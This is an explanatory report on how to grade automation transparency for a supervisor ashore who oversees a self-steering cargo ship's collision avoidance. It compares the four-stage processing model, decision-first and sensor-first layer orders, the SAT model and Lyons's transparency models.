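# Automation transparency graded by information-processing stage

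## What it means to show the stages of an automated system's work

Automation transparency is the degree to which a display shows a person what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, treat it mainly as a problem of interface design. The problem arises wherever a person is responsible for a machine's work, including in nuclear control rooms, in air traffic control, in the command of uncrewed vehicles and, more recently, at sea.

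A cargo ship that steers itself around other traffic may have an empty bridge and a supervisor in a control centre ashore. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, describes the supervisor's job as monitoring the ship, assisting it, and taking over when circumstances require. If another vessel appears dead ahead on the opposite course and the ship's computer is about to order a turn to starboard, the supervisor's screen could show only the planned turn, add the computer's grounds for turning, or also add every radar contact and the condition of every sensor. Van de Merwe and colleagues doubt both extremes, because showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor, while a few isolated items would not give the full picture. A designer who wants something in between needs a principled way to divide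 up the computer's work.

### The four stages

The division most relevant here comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* sorts the functions a machine can take over into four classes: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. The classes follow a simplified picture of how people process information, and each stage works on what the previous one produced. Van de Merwe's (2023) slides, *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, list what the stages produce on a ship: detected objects, a risk picture, planned actions, and the execution of those actions.

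In the head-on encounter, the stages run roughly as follows. During information acquisition, the system registers radar echoes, chart data and the radio messages in which other ships broadcast their identity and position, and produces a list of objects. Information analysis then estimates the risk from what kind of vessel each object is, how close it will pass and what sort of encounter is developing. It identifies one motor vessel as being on a collision course, while a second may matter only because the avoiding turn must also clear it. Decision selection combines this estimate with the collision regulations, which determine who must give way, and produces a plan, such as a turn of 12 degrees to starboard. Action implementation converts the plan into movements of the rudder and engine. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that this last stage only executes the plan and processes no information,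 so there is no reasoning in it to disclose, though a supervisor may well want to know whether the ship is turning.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens instead wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they proposed to judge each option largely by its consequences for the people involved. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested such options in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They had people supervise a simulated life-support system with one of three aids for handling faults, each of which automated one more stage than the one before. The first aid diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the right remedies, and the third also carried out those remedies once the operator had confirmed them.

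Some researchers doubt that the model is much use for that original purpose. Jamieson and Skraaning report, from twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, that human factors models predicted operators' performance poorly.

The model later gained a second use, in which the same four stages can help a designer choose which information to *disclose*. Van de Merwe names both uses, deciding which parts of the system to automate or which information to show the human supervisor. Researchers on self-driving cars also applied the stages to disclosure. *Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles* reports an experiment in which 45 participants tried five displays that contained some, all or none of the four functions.

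This second use of the model, organising a display, is less demanding because the stages need only sort information into sensible categories. They can do that even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right about prediction. But a sorting scheme gives no reason to expect that any particular category will help the person at the screen, so experiments have to settle whether it does.

How much of a task a machine does, its *level of automation*, is separate from how much of its working it shows, its transparency, but the field unfortunately speaks of "levels" for both. If the ship performs all four stages by itself while the screen ashore shows a moving dot, the level of automation is very high and transparency is close to nil. If an officer on the bridge instead steers with an aid that only proposes a course, and the aid displays every contact, its estimate of each risk and its reasons for preferring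 that course, the machine does less and shows far more. Anyone comparing two displays should check that only transparency has changed. Otherwise, a benefit that seems to come from better information may come from the machine having done more of the work.

### What a supervisor needs to know

The person ashore exercises *supervisory control*, which means monitoring an automated system and intervening when needed. In the version that Cummings and Thornburg describe in *Paying Attention to the Man behind the Curtain*, the automation controls the physical plant, and the operators interact with the plant only through the automation. This is almost literally true of a remote ship, because the supervisor has no window and sees the sea through the equipment being supervised.

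That picture is usually called *situation awareness*. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes it as knowledge relevant to the task being performed and follows the psychologist Mica Endsley in dividing it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is present, such as a ship ahead. Level 2 is understanding it, for example that the ship is on a collision course and we must give way. Level 3 is projecting what will happen, for example that the two ships will pass at a safe distance after the turn.

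People who supervise automation need to be aware of the automated system as well as its surroundings. When Pokam Meguia, Chauvin and Debernard turned the three levels into design questions for self-driving cars (what should the driver perceive, understand and project?), they asked for projections of both the outside environment and the system. A supervisor who knows exactly where the other ship is still needs to know whether the computer has detected it.

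These levels describe what a person knows, whereas the processing stages describe what a machine does. The two are easy to confuse because both run from raw data towards something more useful. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, a rival scheme, grades displays by the person's needs rather than by processing stage.

*Mental workload* is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, explain why transparency could either raise or lower it. Additional information gives the supervisor more to read and interpret, which should raise workload. But a supervisor who can read the machine's assessment no longer has to infer it from the ship's behaviour, which should lower workload. Much presumably depends on the design of the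 display, not just on the amount of information in it.

### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley restates what she calls the *automation conundrum*: the more automation a system contains, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over manually. Her title refers to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation tends to make the remaining human job both harder and more important.

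A supervisor who has checked several hundred correct manoeuvres reasonably concludes that checking achieves nothing, and stops paying attention. When a failure comes, it is likely to be in an unusual situation, because the machine handles the usual ones. According to a NASA presentation on the psychology of operators, people may then fail to notice that something is wrong, or notice but fail to understand what it is. Even someone who notices and understands the problem may have to act with rusty skills.

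Experiments give decent support for part of this. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which an aid for a simulated life-support system gave a wrong diagnosis. Between 21% and 75% of participants, depending on the study, followed it. Most of them had not properly checked the diagnosis against the other information available, and the tendency was stronger among people who had never experienced a failure of the aid, as one would expect if reliability itself makes people less attentive.

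There is weaker evidence that *more* automation makes matters worse. Manzey and colleagues compared the three aids and found over-reliance regardless of how much the aid did. The only problem specific to the most automated aid was difficulty returning to manual control. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people with the more automated aid checked its diagnoses for longer and coped better after a breakdown, although differences in time pressure make that result hard to interpret.

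Accident records are consistent with Endsley. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a study of large airlines from 1972 to 2013 that found 26 accidents in which the crew had serious trouble understanding the automation and working with it. This count doesn't measure how many accidents automation prevented, but it does show where danger remains. Autonomous shipping appears to be similar. The review by Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, finds that unsafe human control actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, the situations the supervisor is there to handle.

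Transparency is supposed to ease this problem. Zou and Borst (2026) argue in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* that without some insight into the machine's reasoning, operators can only follow its suggestions blindly or distrust it and do everything by hand. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir describe a potential "free lunch", in which a better display makes the supervisor more effective without sacrificing the benefits of automation.

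There are reasons to doubt that transparency brings only benefits. Endsley attributes the loss of situation awareness to poor information displays, lapses of vigilance and a loss of mental engagement. A more transparent display acts directly on only the first of these. It may help with vigilance by making checks quicker, but it can do little for a supervisor who is not looking at the screen. Designers also can't count on people to ask for information when they need it, because people are bad judges of their own awareness. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very poor correlation between people's own ratings of their awareness and objective measures of it. Van de Merwe adds that important information can get lost among less important details, and that seeing into a system has limited value for someone who has no means of controlling it.

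### Seeing through and seeing into

"Transparency" has two almost opposite meanings in engineering. In the *seeing-through* sense, a transparent machine is one the user does not notice. The operator of a remote-controlled robot arm with fast enough feedback feels as if they are handling the object directly. In the *seeing-into* sense, a transparent machine has a display that shows the user how it works. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, consider this conflict serious enough to prefer the word "apparency" for the second sense. Their proposal is sensible, but most of the literature still uses "transparency", and this report uses it in the seeing-into sense from here on.

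Their main example of the choice between the two is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wing, made pilots more likely to angle the aircraft too steeply upwards during takeoff. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down without alerting the pilots whenever a sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the transition training, and no display showed pilots what it was doing or would do next. In two accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the software, the crews tried to counteract a system they could not understand, and 346 people died.

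Skraaning and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that machines should always show their working, and give electronic stability control in cars as a counterexample. It corrects skids without telling the driver anything and saves thousands of lives a year, and it is hard to see what explaining its actions would add. They leave open which features of a problem should decide whether a machine shows its working. A plausible test is whether safety depends on a person stepping in. Stability control requires the driver only to drive, whereas MCAS relied on pilots to counteract it if it went wrong but withheld the information they needed to do so. By this test, the self-steering ship clearly should show its working, because it has a supervisor in case someone needs to intervene.

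### Layers and levels

A *transparency layer* is the displayed information that belongs to one processing stage. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) use "layer" in this sense when they propose disclosing a ship's perceived information, internal reasoning, decisions and planned actions as layers. For instance, the radar contacts and sensor readings make up one layer, and the estimates of collision risk make up another.

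In an experiment that compares displays, a display's *transparency level* is the set of layers it shows. A screen that shows only the planned turn is at a different level from one that also shows the risk estimates behind it. If we leave aside action implementation, which contains no reasoning, three layers remain. A designer can switch each of them on or off, which makes eight possible displays, including the blank one. Some pairs have an obvious order because one display contains everything in the other. But a screen that shows only the sensor data and one that shows only the decision have no such order, and the four-stage model does not determine which of them a supervisor should see first.

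## Turning each stage into a display layer

Van de Merwe and colleagues used the stage model to design finished screens for a ship that avoids collisions by itself. They observed and interviewed navigators, worked out what information a supervisor would need, sorted it by processing stage, drew the resulting layers on a radar screen, and checked the drawings with more navigators.

### What the supervisor needs to know

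Eleven navigators took part in the interviews and the observations on the bridge, according to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that brings the team's articles together. Van de Merwe's slides show that the researchers also used the collision regulations, written procedures, traffic situations and case studies.

They then carried out a goal-directed task analysis, which works from a person's goal to the decisions it requires, and then to the information needed for each decision. In a head-on encounter, for example, the goal is to pass safely. To decide whether there is a risk of collision, the navigator needs the *closest point of approach* (CPA), the smallest distance that will separate the two ships if they move as predicted. The navigator must also decide which ship gives way. That depends on the type of the other vessel, because a motor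 vessel has to keep clear of one that is fishing.

The team analysed both the navigator's present job and the future job of supervising a collision avoidance system. The supervisor no longer works out the turn but judges whether the computer's turn is a good one. This requires information that a navigator steering by hand never needs, such as which ships the computer has registered.

Eleven navigators is a respectable sample for this kind of study. Sharma interviewed seven for an earlier analysis of what navigators need to know. The weakness is that navigators' expertise comes from avoiding collisions themselves. They can say what they look at when they do that, but the researchers had to infer part of what a person would want to know when a computer does it.

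### Sorting the items

A task analysis produces a long list but no guidance on how much of it to show or when. The team used the four-stage model to divide the list, aiming for what van de Merwe and colleagues called "unique and distinct" layers. Van de Merwe's slides use more nautical names for the same four stages (condition detection, condition analysis, action planning and action control).

This step seems to have been done without navigators. The dissertation describes it as adapting a model, and mentions navigators only for the steps before and after it. This matters because several items do not obviously belong in any one layer.

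### Drawing the layers and checking them

Five navigators helped develop the displays. They were probably the navigator who built the test situations and the four who reviewed the team's work in two workshops.

A navy-certified navigator with five years' experience created 70 traffic situations in a desktop simulator. They included head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, and some with no risk of collision. In half of the situations, obstacles limited where the ship could go to avoid the other vessel. Two independent navigators, with five and eight years' experience, then spent a day and a half reviewing the situations. They judged whether the ship was in a collision situation, what type it was and whether the ship had to give way, and rated each situation for realism, complexity and likelihood. When their judgments differed from the intended ones, the team discussed the difference and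 noted how to improve the situation.

The second workshop tested the layers. Two other navigators, with 5 and 19 years' experience, looked at five situations with the layers drawn in and described aloud what they understood. Van de Merwe and colleagues asked them how the *system* would solve the conflict, not how they would solve it themselves. This was sensible because an experienced navigator can often guess the right manoeuvre from the traffic alone, and a correct guess would not show whether the display worked. The team used the navigators' comments and corrections in the final version.

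Two people can spot a confusing symbol or a missing item, but they can't show that a display improves supervision. The team left that to a later experiment with 34 navigators. The test situations contained no technical failures or bad weather, and the ship was never in direct conflict with more than one other vessel. The navigators therefore checked whether the layers make a working system understandable, but not whether they help someone catch a broken one.

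### One encounter on three displays

The published example is a head-on encounter. All three displays are built on an ordinary radar picture centred on the supervised ship, so even the sparsest display lets the supervisor see the surrounding traffic.

The first display adds only the decision layer. A line shows the ship's planned track over the next 18 minutes, which covers three six-minute manoeuvring steps. The letters "GW" mean the ship intends to give way, and a panel on the left gives its current and next actions, including its speed. The supervisor can see that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard. The display gives no reason for the turn, although in a simple encounter the radar picture may make the reason obvious.

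The second display keeps all of this and adds the analysis layer. One ship is now red because its predicted CPA is below the permitted minimum and it poses the highest risk. Another is orange because the computer has to take it into account during the turn. Short labels next to these ships give the type of conflict and the type of vessel, such as "HO" for head-on and "MV" for motor vessel. A marking around the supervised ship shows where it has room to manoeuvre over the next six minutes. Tables at the side give more details about the other ships and the factors the computer used to determine a safe speed. A supervisor who wondered why the ship was turning by 12 degrees and not 30 can now see that the orange ship may limit how far it can turn.

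The third display adds the acquisition layer. Every object the computer has detected, including those not involved in the encounter, now has a green circle and an initial classification. The side tables also show the status of the ship's sensors. The display now contains everything the task analysis identified, so the screen is full.

Action implementation has no layer in this scheme, since it involves no reasoning. The decision layer does include some information about execution, because its panel lists the current action beside the next one. If the rudder jammed, the supervisor could discover it by seeing that the ship was not following its planned track. A designer worried about steering failures might still want a separate layer for rudder and engine response, so that the supervisor did not have to spot the mismatch unaided.

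### Why the layers start with the decision

The computer works from sensing to decision, but the displays add information about these stages in reverse order, starting with the planned manoeuvre. Because the stage model doesn't rank the stages, van de Merwe and colleagues ask what a supervisor would want to know at a minimum, and suggest that it is whether the system can avoid the collision at all. The planned manoeuvre is the closest indication of this. A supervisor who is satisfied with the plan can stop there, and one who has doubts can "dig deeper" into the risk estimates and then into the data behind them.

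This argument about how people work is plausible, and it is presented as no more than that. The main attraction is that supervisors have less to inspect. A supervisor who began with the sensors would have to check every buoy and distant ship before finding out whether anything was about to happen.

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) provides a little supporting evidence from four experienced deck officers, who were shown a ship's proposed manoeuvres with short explanations. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first and simplest encounter because the planned track was enough to understand what the ship was doing. Another thought explanations could be useful when several ships were involved. The decision-first order would lead us to expect both responses, although four people is a very small sample.

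The order works less well when the decision is surprising. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration* (2023) gives the example of a highly automated car that suddenly instructs its driver to move into the opposite lane. Most drivers would refuse, which would be a mistake if the car had detected an obstacle they couldn't see. Displaying the instruction more clearly would not help, because the driver needs the reason at the same time as the instruction.

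### The case for starting with the sensors

A more serious problem with decision-first disclosure is that it relies on a doubtful-looking plan to prompt the supervisor to look further, and a plan based on bad data may look sound. Suppose that in the head-on encounter the computer has failed to detect a small boat to starboard. A 12-degree turn to starboard is what a good navigator would expect for the ships the computer *has* detected, so the supervisor approves of the turn and has no reason to open the layer that would expose the error.

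The alternative is for the supervisor to check what the system has sensed, then how it has interpreted the data, and only then what it plans to do. The two orders expose different failures first:

- **A ship the sensors missed.** The sensor-first order gives the supervisor a chance to notice this immediately, while the decision-first order leaves it until last. The exception is when the boat is visible on the underlying radar picture and the planned track runs close to it, in which case an attentive supervisor may spot the problem from the decision layer alone.
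- **A misclassified ship.** Suppose the computer labels a fishing vessel at work as an ordinary motor vessel. Two motor vessels that meet head-on must both turn to starboard, so the computer may plan a small turn on the assumption that the other vessel will turn too. In principle, this error belongs to the middle stage and comes second in either order. In the published displays, however, the acquisition layer already includes an initial classification, so a supervisor who started there could find the error at the first step.
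- **A poor manoeuvre chosen from a correct picture.** If the computer has every ship right and nevertheless plans a turn to port, the decision layer exposes the mistake at a glance. A supervisor who started with the sensors would first confirm that two stages were in perfect order, and might have little time left by the third.

Even the sensor-first order gives limited protection against a missed ship. The acquisition layer puts a green circle on each ship the computer has detected, so a missed ship has no circle. To notice the omission, the supervisor needs other evidence that the ship exists, such as a radar echo without a circle. If the radar also missed the ship, all three layers could look correct, and only an independent source, such as a camera or a radio call, would reveal it. The sensor status tables also help, because a failed sensor gives the supervisor a reason to be suspicious.

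Mariners worry about this stage. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 people with a nautical background, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents mentioned faulty sensor input and jammed or faked satellite positioning signals among the disadvantages of an automated assistant. The survey collected opinions about where failures will come from and did not measure how often they occur.

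The survey procedure resembled the sensor-first order. Respondents looked at a chart and the positions of other ships, wrote down what they would do, and only then saw the same situation with the assistant's output. They tended to disagree that the assistant's output had changed what they intended to do. This offers only limited reassurance that people won't simply adopt the machine's answer, because the assistant was always right and the respondents' own judgements were mostly right too, so they seldom had any reason to change.

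Berning (2021) made the most direct comparison of two orders of presenting information in *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, which tested displays for an algorithm that reroutes aircraft. A top-down version started with the solution and gradually added its physical basis. A bottom-up version started with the constraints on the algorithm and worked towards the solution. The ten participants answered questions about the automation's strategy significantly better with the top-down version. Berning found the bottom-up version more useful for predicting the algorithm's rationale for particular decisions.

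Neither order was clearly better. The result is also hard to apply to the missed boat, because the bottom-up version started from the algorithm's constraints rather than raw sensor data, and the experiment measured how well people understood static traffic situations, not how quickly they caught errors. Jose and colleagues' study doesn't address this case either, since their simulated system had perfect data on the other ships' positions.

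The better order therefore probably depends on which stage is most likely to fail. If the planning software is new and the sensors are excellent, it makes sense to look at the plan first. In fog, or among small boats that reflect radar poorly, the supervisor would do better to start with what the system has detected. Time also matters, because a supervisor with 18 minutes of planned track ahead can check the sensors before the plan, but one with two minutes may not be able to.

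### Eight possible displays

Both orders add layers one at a time, but a designer can show any combination. Each of the three layers can be on or off, which gives 2³ = 8 displays. A separate layer for action implementation would double this to 16. The table assumes that the ordinary radar picture is always visible and that each layer has the same contents as in the published example.

| Layers shown | What the supervisor can check | What the supervisor cannot check |
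|---|---|---|
| None | Whether the ship's movements so far look sensible on the radar | What the computer has detected, how it rates the risks, or what it will do next |
| Decision | Whether the planned track looks safe and lawful given the visible traffic | Whether the plan rests on a correct picture or is right by luck |
| Decision + analysis | Whether the plan suits the risks that the computer has identified | Whether the computer detected an unmarked ship and dismissed it, or missed it altogether |
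| Decision + analysis + acquisition | Whether detections, risk estimates and plan are each correct and fit together | Whether there is a ship that neither the computer nor the radar has picked up |
| Acquisition | Whether the computer has detected each visible ship, what type it has assigned, and whether the sensors work | Which ships the computer treats as most dangerous, and what it will do about them |
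| Analysis | Whether the computer has marked the right ships as risky and has the conflict type and room to manoeuvre right | What the ship will do, and whether the computer has detected the unmarked ships |
| Analysis + acquisition | Whether the computer's picture of the traffic is complete and its interpretation correct | Whether it will choose a good manoeuvre, until the ship begins to turn |
| Decision + acquisition | Whether the computer has detected the ships near its planned track, and whether the track avoids them | Why it prefers this plan, or whether a bad plan comes from a wrong risk estimate or a poor choice |

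The first four rows form a decision-first ladder, adding one stage at a time from nothing to all three. A sensor-first ladder also has four displays: nothing, acquisition, acquisition with analysis, and all three. The ladders share their first and last displays, so together they use six of the eight. Neither includes analysis alone or decision with acquisition.

Showing only the analysis layer is not very attractive, because the supervisor can see the danger but not the computer's response. It might suit a supervisor who is meant to judge the right manoeuvre before seeing the computer's choice. Combining the decision and acquisition layers looks more useful, because the supervisor can spot a bad turn at once and also check for an undetected boat near the planned track. This combination leaves out the computer's risk estimates, but an experienced navigator can often estimate the risk from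 the radar picture.

Experiments rarely try such combinations. All 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues increased transparency in steps, with each display adding to the one before. This design can show what the acquisition layer adds for someone who already has the other two layers, but not what it would add for someone who has only the plan.

### Items that belong to two stages

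The count of eight is right only if everyone agrees on what belongs in each layer, and they may not. Van de Merwe and colleagues, for example, use the predicted CPA in the analysis layer, where a ship turns red if its CPA is below the minimum. Jose and colleagues started from the same adapted stage model, but they placed their explanations under action planning, which corresponds to decision selection, and those explanations can give the CPA as a reason for a manoeuvre.

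Neither team has made an obvious mistake. Jose and colleagues' system generates a set of candidate routes and calculates a total cost for each one:

*cost of a route = collision risk + breaches of the collision regulations + departures from the intended course and speed + abrupt changes*

The full version has seven terms. The system then chooses the route with the lowest total. Estimating risk is part of information analysis, which the stage model treats as finished before the choice begins, but this planner estimates risk separately for every option while choosing between them.

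Part of the confusion arises because a label that reads only "CPA" can refer to several numbers. Suppose that two ships will pass 0.1 nautical miles apart if neither turns, that the planned turn increases this to 1.0, and that a smaller turn, which the computer rejected, would have given 0.6. The 0.1 describes the danger and exists before the computer considers any manoeuvre, so it fits best under analysis. The 1.0 depends on the plan and helps the supervisor judge whether the plan is good enough, which makes it part of the decision. The 0.6 belongs to the rejected turn and is useful only for explaining the choice.

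Other items in the published displays also fit their layers awkwardly. "GW" appears in the decision layer as a statement of what the ship intends to do, but whether a ship *must* give way follows from analysing the type of encounter. The room to manoeuvre is in the analysis layer, although it lists the options open to the ship. Vessel type and conflict type appear in the analysis layer for the ships that matter most and in the acquisition layer for all the others. Strictly speaking, the computer has to work out that an encounter is head-on, because a sensor does not register this.

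Because of this last overlap, if the computer misclassifies a ship and so treats it as harmless, it may leave that ship out of the analysis layer. The wrong label would then appear only in the acquisition layer, and a supervisor with the second display could not find the error, even though misclassification is by definition an error of analysis.

The layer an item is assigned to hardly matters to someone using a single display, as long as the item is on the screen, but it matters a great deal when comparing experiments. Suppose two teams both measure how much supervisors improve when the analysis layer is added to the decision layer. One team has put the CPA in the decision layer, so its participants see it from the start. The other has put it in the analysis layer, so its participants see it only on the richer display. If the CPA is what helps, the second team will find that the analysis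 layer improves performance and the first will find that it makes little difference, and both findings will be correct for the displays tested.

Something like this may already have happened. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an earlier review of experiments using the SAT model, the scheme based on the person's needs. The experiments differed in what information they assigned to each level, and the reviewers thought this could have affected the outcomes. Ship displays have the same problem. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) also call the parts of their display "transparency layers", but they designed them around situation awareness. In such a scheme, a predicted CPA would presumably count as projection because it concerns the future, regardless of which part of the computer's processing produced it.

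Authors could avoid much of the trouble by publishing a full list of the items on each display and the rule for sorting them. One workable rule is to put each item under the stage whose calculation produces it, which would separate the CPA on present courses from the CPA after the planned turn. Readers comparing two experiments should start with what was on the screens, since displays with the same layer names may have different contents.

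## Other ways of grading transparency

Experimenters have used the SAT model more often than the stage model. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight used displays based on the SAT model, one used a scheme by Joseph Lyons, and the rest drew on a mixture of sources. The SAT model and Lyons's scheme both come from American military research on robots, and neither divides information by processing stage.

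### The SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed the model at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They took Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting) and worked out what a machine would have to disclose to support each.

SAT level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goals and intentions, and the action it proposes. SAT level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account and the opportunities its surroundings offer. SAT level 3 covers the predicted outcome, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions. In the head-on encounter, level 1 would include the planned turn of 12 degrees to starboard. Level 2 would include the danger from the oncoming ship and the second vessel that limits the turn. Level 3 would include the predicted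 distance between the ships as they pass and the uncertainty in that figure.

SAT levels need not build on each other as Endsley's do, and Chen and colleagues did not intend them to. In Endsley's model, an operator must notice a ship before they can understand what it is doing. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, which are levels 1 and 3, without level 2. A supervisor two minutes from a collision might do well with "turning 12 degrees, will pass at 1.0 nautical mile". None of the 17 experiments tested this combination, because all of them added each level on top of the lower ones.

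One of the model's two other roots is the belief-desire-intention framework, a way of describing machines that pursue goals, which Rao and Georgeff set out in 1995. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) defines beliefs as the machine's information about the world, desires as the goals it could pursue, and intentions as the goals it has committed to. The ship's computer might hold the belief that the vessel ahead is a motor vessel, the desires to keep clear of it and to arrive on time, and the intention to turn now. The goals and intentions at SAT level 1 correspond closely to desires and intentions in this framework.

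The other root is work by Lee and See (2004) on what people's trust in automation depends on. They named three things:

- *purpose*, or whether people are using the automation as its designer intended
- *process*, or whether its algorithms suit the task
- *performance*, or how reliable, predictable and capable it is

Lee later proposed that displays should show all three, along with their history, in simplified form. Chen and colleagues adopted the three terms but changed the meaning of "purpose", which at SAT level 1 is the machine's current goal. A ship's computer can have a sensible goal, such as passing an oncoming vessel safely, while working in sea ice that its designers never planned for. The crew could not tell this from the goal on the screen.

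Although the model grew out of research on trust, Chen and colleagues say it is not meant to make people trust machines more. If a display shows that a machine is unreliable, people should trust it less.

Uncertainty is probably the hardest part of level 3 to display. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, although the odds rise roughly fivefold, from 19:1 to 99:1. They say the research on the best format is far from clear, but they lean towards ranges and graphics over bare probabilities. A ship's screen, for example, might show a widening band around another vessel's predicted track.

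### The 2018 revision

In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) kept the three levels, called them independent, and added two things.

The first addition is a set of loops between the levels. The chosen plan limits which outcomes the machine can predict, and if the actual outcome differs from the predicted one, the machine plans again. For example, if the oncoming ship turns the wrong way, the predicted passing distance shrinks, the computer has to find a new plan, and the reasons on the screen change too. If the display updated only the planned track, the supervisor would still see the reasons for the abandoned manoeuvre.

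The revision also makes transparency two-way. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give the example of a plan that respects three constraints, one of which the operator knows from other sources to be unimportant. An operator who can see the constraints can tell the machine to ignore that one. Similarly, a supervisor ashore might have heard by radio that the second vessel is about to stop, and so know that the ship has more room to turn than the computer assumes. The machine must be able to use such input, and they say the revised model is most relevant to machines that can learn from people or at least understand them. If the supervisor can only let the ship continue or take over, the original version covers nearly everything.

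### Lyons's models

*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013), published a year before the SAT model, sorts information by subject. Lyons thought researchers had treated transparency too narrowly, as explanations of a robot's behaviour, and listed four "models" that a robot should convey to a person.

The *intentional model* covers why the robot exists and how it will treat people in general, including whether it might ever override an order. The *task model* covers the robot's current goal, its progress, its errors, and its capabilities under the present conditions. Lyons gives the example of a rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense to an operator who knows the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but if the robot is supposed to be returning to base, something has gone wrong.

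The *analytical model* covers the principles by which the robot makes decisions. Zou and Borst later built a taxonomy around this subject. If an operator knows that a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors, the operator will know to take more control after learning that someone has tampered with the sensors. The *environment model* covers the robot's understanding of terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

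Lyons also says the robot should have two models of the person and show that it has them. The *teamwork model* records who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. Lyons uses the four processing stages here, but only to describe the division of labour. The *human state model* records the person's mental, emotional and physical condition, so that the robot could offer to do more when its operator is overloaded.

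The teamwork model fills a gap in the stage scheme. Suppose the ship's computer is waiting for approval before it turns, while the supervisor believes it will turn by itself. The screen could show all three layers of the stage scheme correctly, and the ship would still hold its course towards the other vessel. The original SAT model also has no obvious place to show whether the computer needs approval, although the 2018 revision does.

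Lyons also suggests that people can learn the intentional and analytical models through training instead of from a display. This seems right, since a collision avoidance system's purpose does not change during a voyage and the display has little spare space.

### The same items under three schemes

The table places six items from the ship example under each scheme. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Lyons wrote about ships, so the last two columns apply their definitions and examples to a new case, and some placements are debatable.

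| Item | Processing stage | SAT model | Lyons's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor status (the radar is working) | Information acquisition | No clear level, most often 1 | Task, as a capability, or environment if the weather is degrading the radar |
| Target class (the ship ahead is a motor vessel) | Information analysis, although the published ship displays give a first classification with the acquisition layer | 1 as part of the machine's picture of its surroundings, 2 as a reason for the turn | Environment |
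| Collision risk (the ship ahead is dangerous) | Information analysis | 2 | Environment, or analytical if the display shows how the computer estimates risk |
| Planned turn (12 degrees to starboard) | Decision selection | 1 | Task |
| Predicted miss distance after the turn (1.0 nautical mile) | Decision selection | 3 | Task, loosely, because it indicates whether the ship will achieve its goal |
| Confidence in that distance | No stage of its own | 3 | Task, as reliability under present conditions |

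No item falls under Lyons's intentional model, because none of them concerns what the system is for.

The stage scheme and the SAT model differ most in how they treat projection and uncertainty. The SAT model gives them their own level, while the stage scheme spreads them across stages. Forecasts such as the CPA are split between analysis and decision selection. Confidence can apply to the output of any stage, including whether a boat is present, what kind of boat it is, and whether the turn will clear it. A careful designer could therefore fill all three layers of the stage scheme without thinking to show how confident the computer is.

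Raw input data, by contrast, has a stage to itself, but the SAT definitions barely mention it, and Chen and colleagues' examples spread it across all three levels. For a system that plans missions for several uncrewed vehicles, they put sensor feeds and weather reports at level 1. For a robot that accompanies soldiers, they put a notice that the robot lacks some information it needs at level 2. They mention a weather report too old to rely on at level 3, as a limit on reliability. By analogy, a live radar picture, a missing one and an out-of-date one would belong to three different SAT levels, although all of them concern the same radar. Someone using SAT as a checklist might easily leave out the list of detected objects, which is the layer most likely to reveal that the computer has missed a boat.

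Displays based on the two schemes are similar at first but differ at the highest level of transparency. The decision-first ship displays begin with the planned manoeuvre and then add the reasons for it, and a series built on SAT does roughly the same. The fullest ship display also shows what the computer has detected, which makes it easier to notice a boat the computer has missed. The fullest SAT display instead adds the machine's predictions, so it is easier to see that a turn will end too close to another vessel. Tests of "the highest level of transparency" therefore measure help with different problems in the two traditions.

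### Following the machine or following the person

These disagreements arise because the stage scheme places an item according to which part of the machine's processing produced it, while SAT places it according to what the person needs it for.

The best argument for sorting information by the machine's processing stages is that it helps people trace faults. A display divided by stage lets the supervisor find where an error entered. If the detections are right but the risk estimates are wrong, the supervisor can keep using the detections while distrusting the estimates and everything that depends on them. The sorting rule is also fairly objective, because engineers can usually tell from the software which component calculates a number, but not what a supervisor will use it for. There are exceptions, such as a planner that estimates risk while choosing a route.

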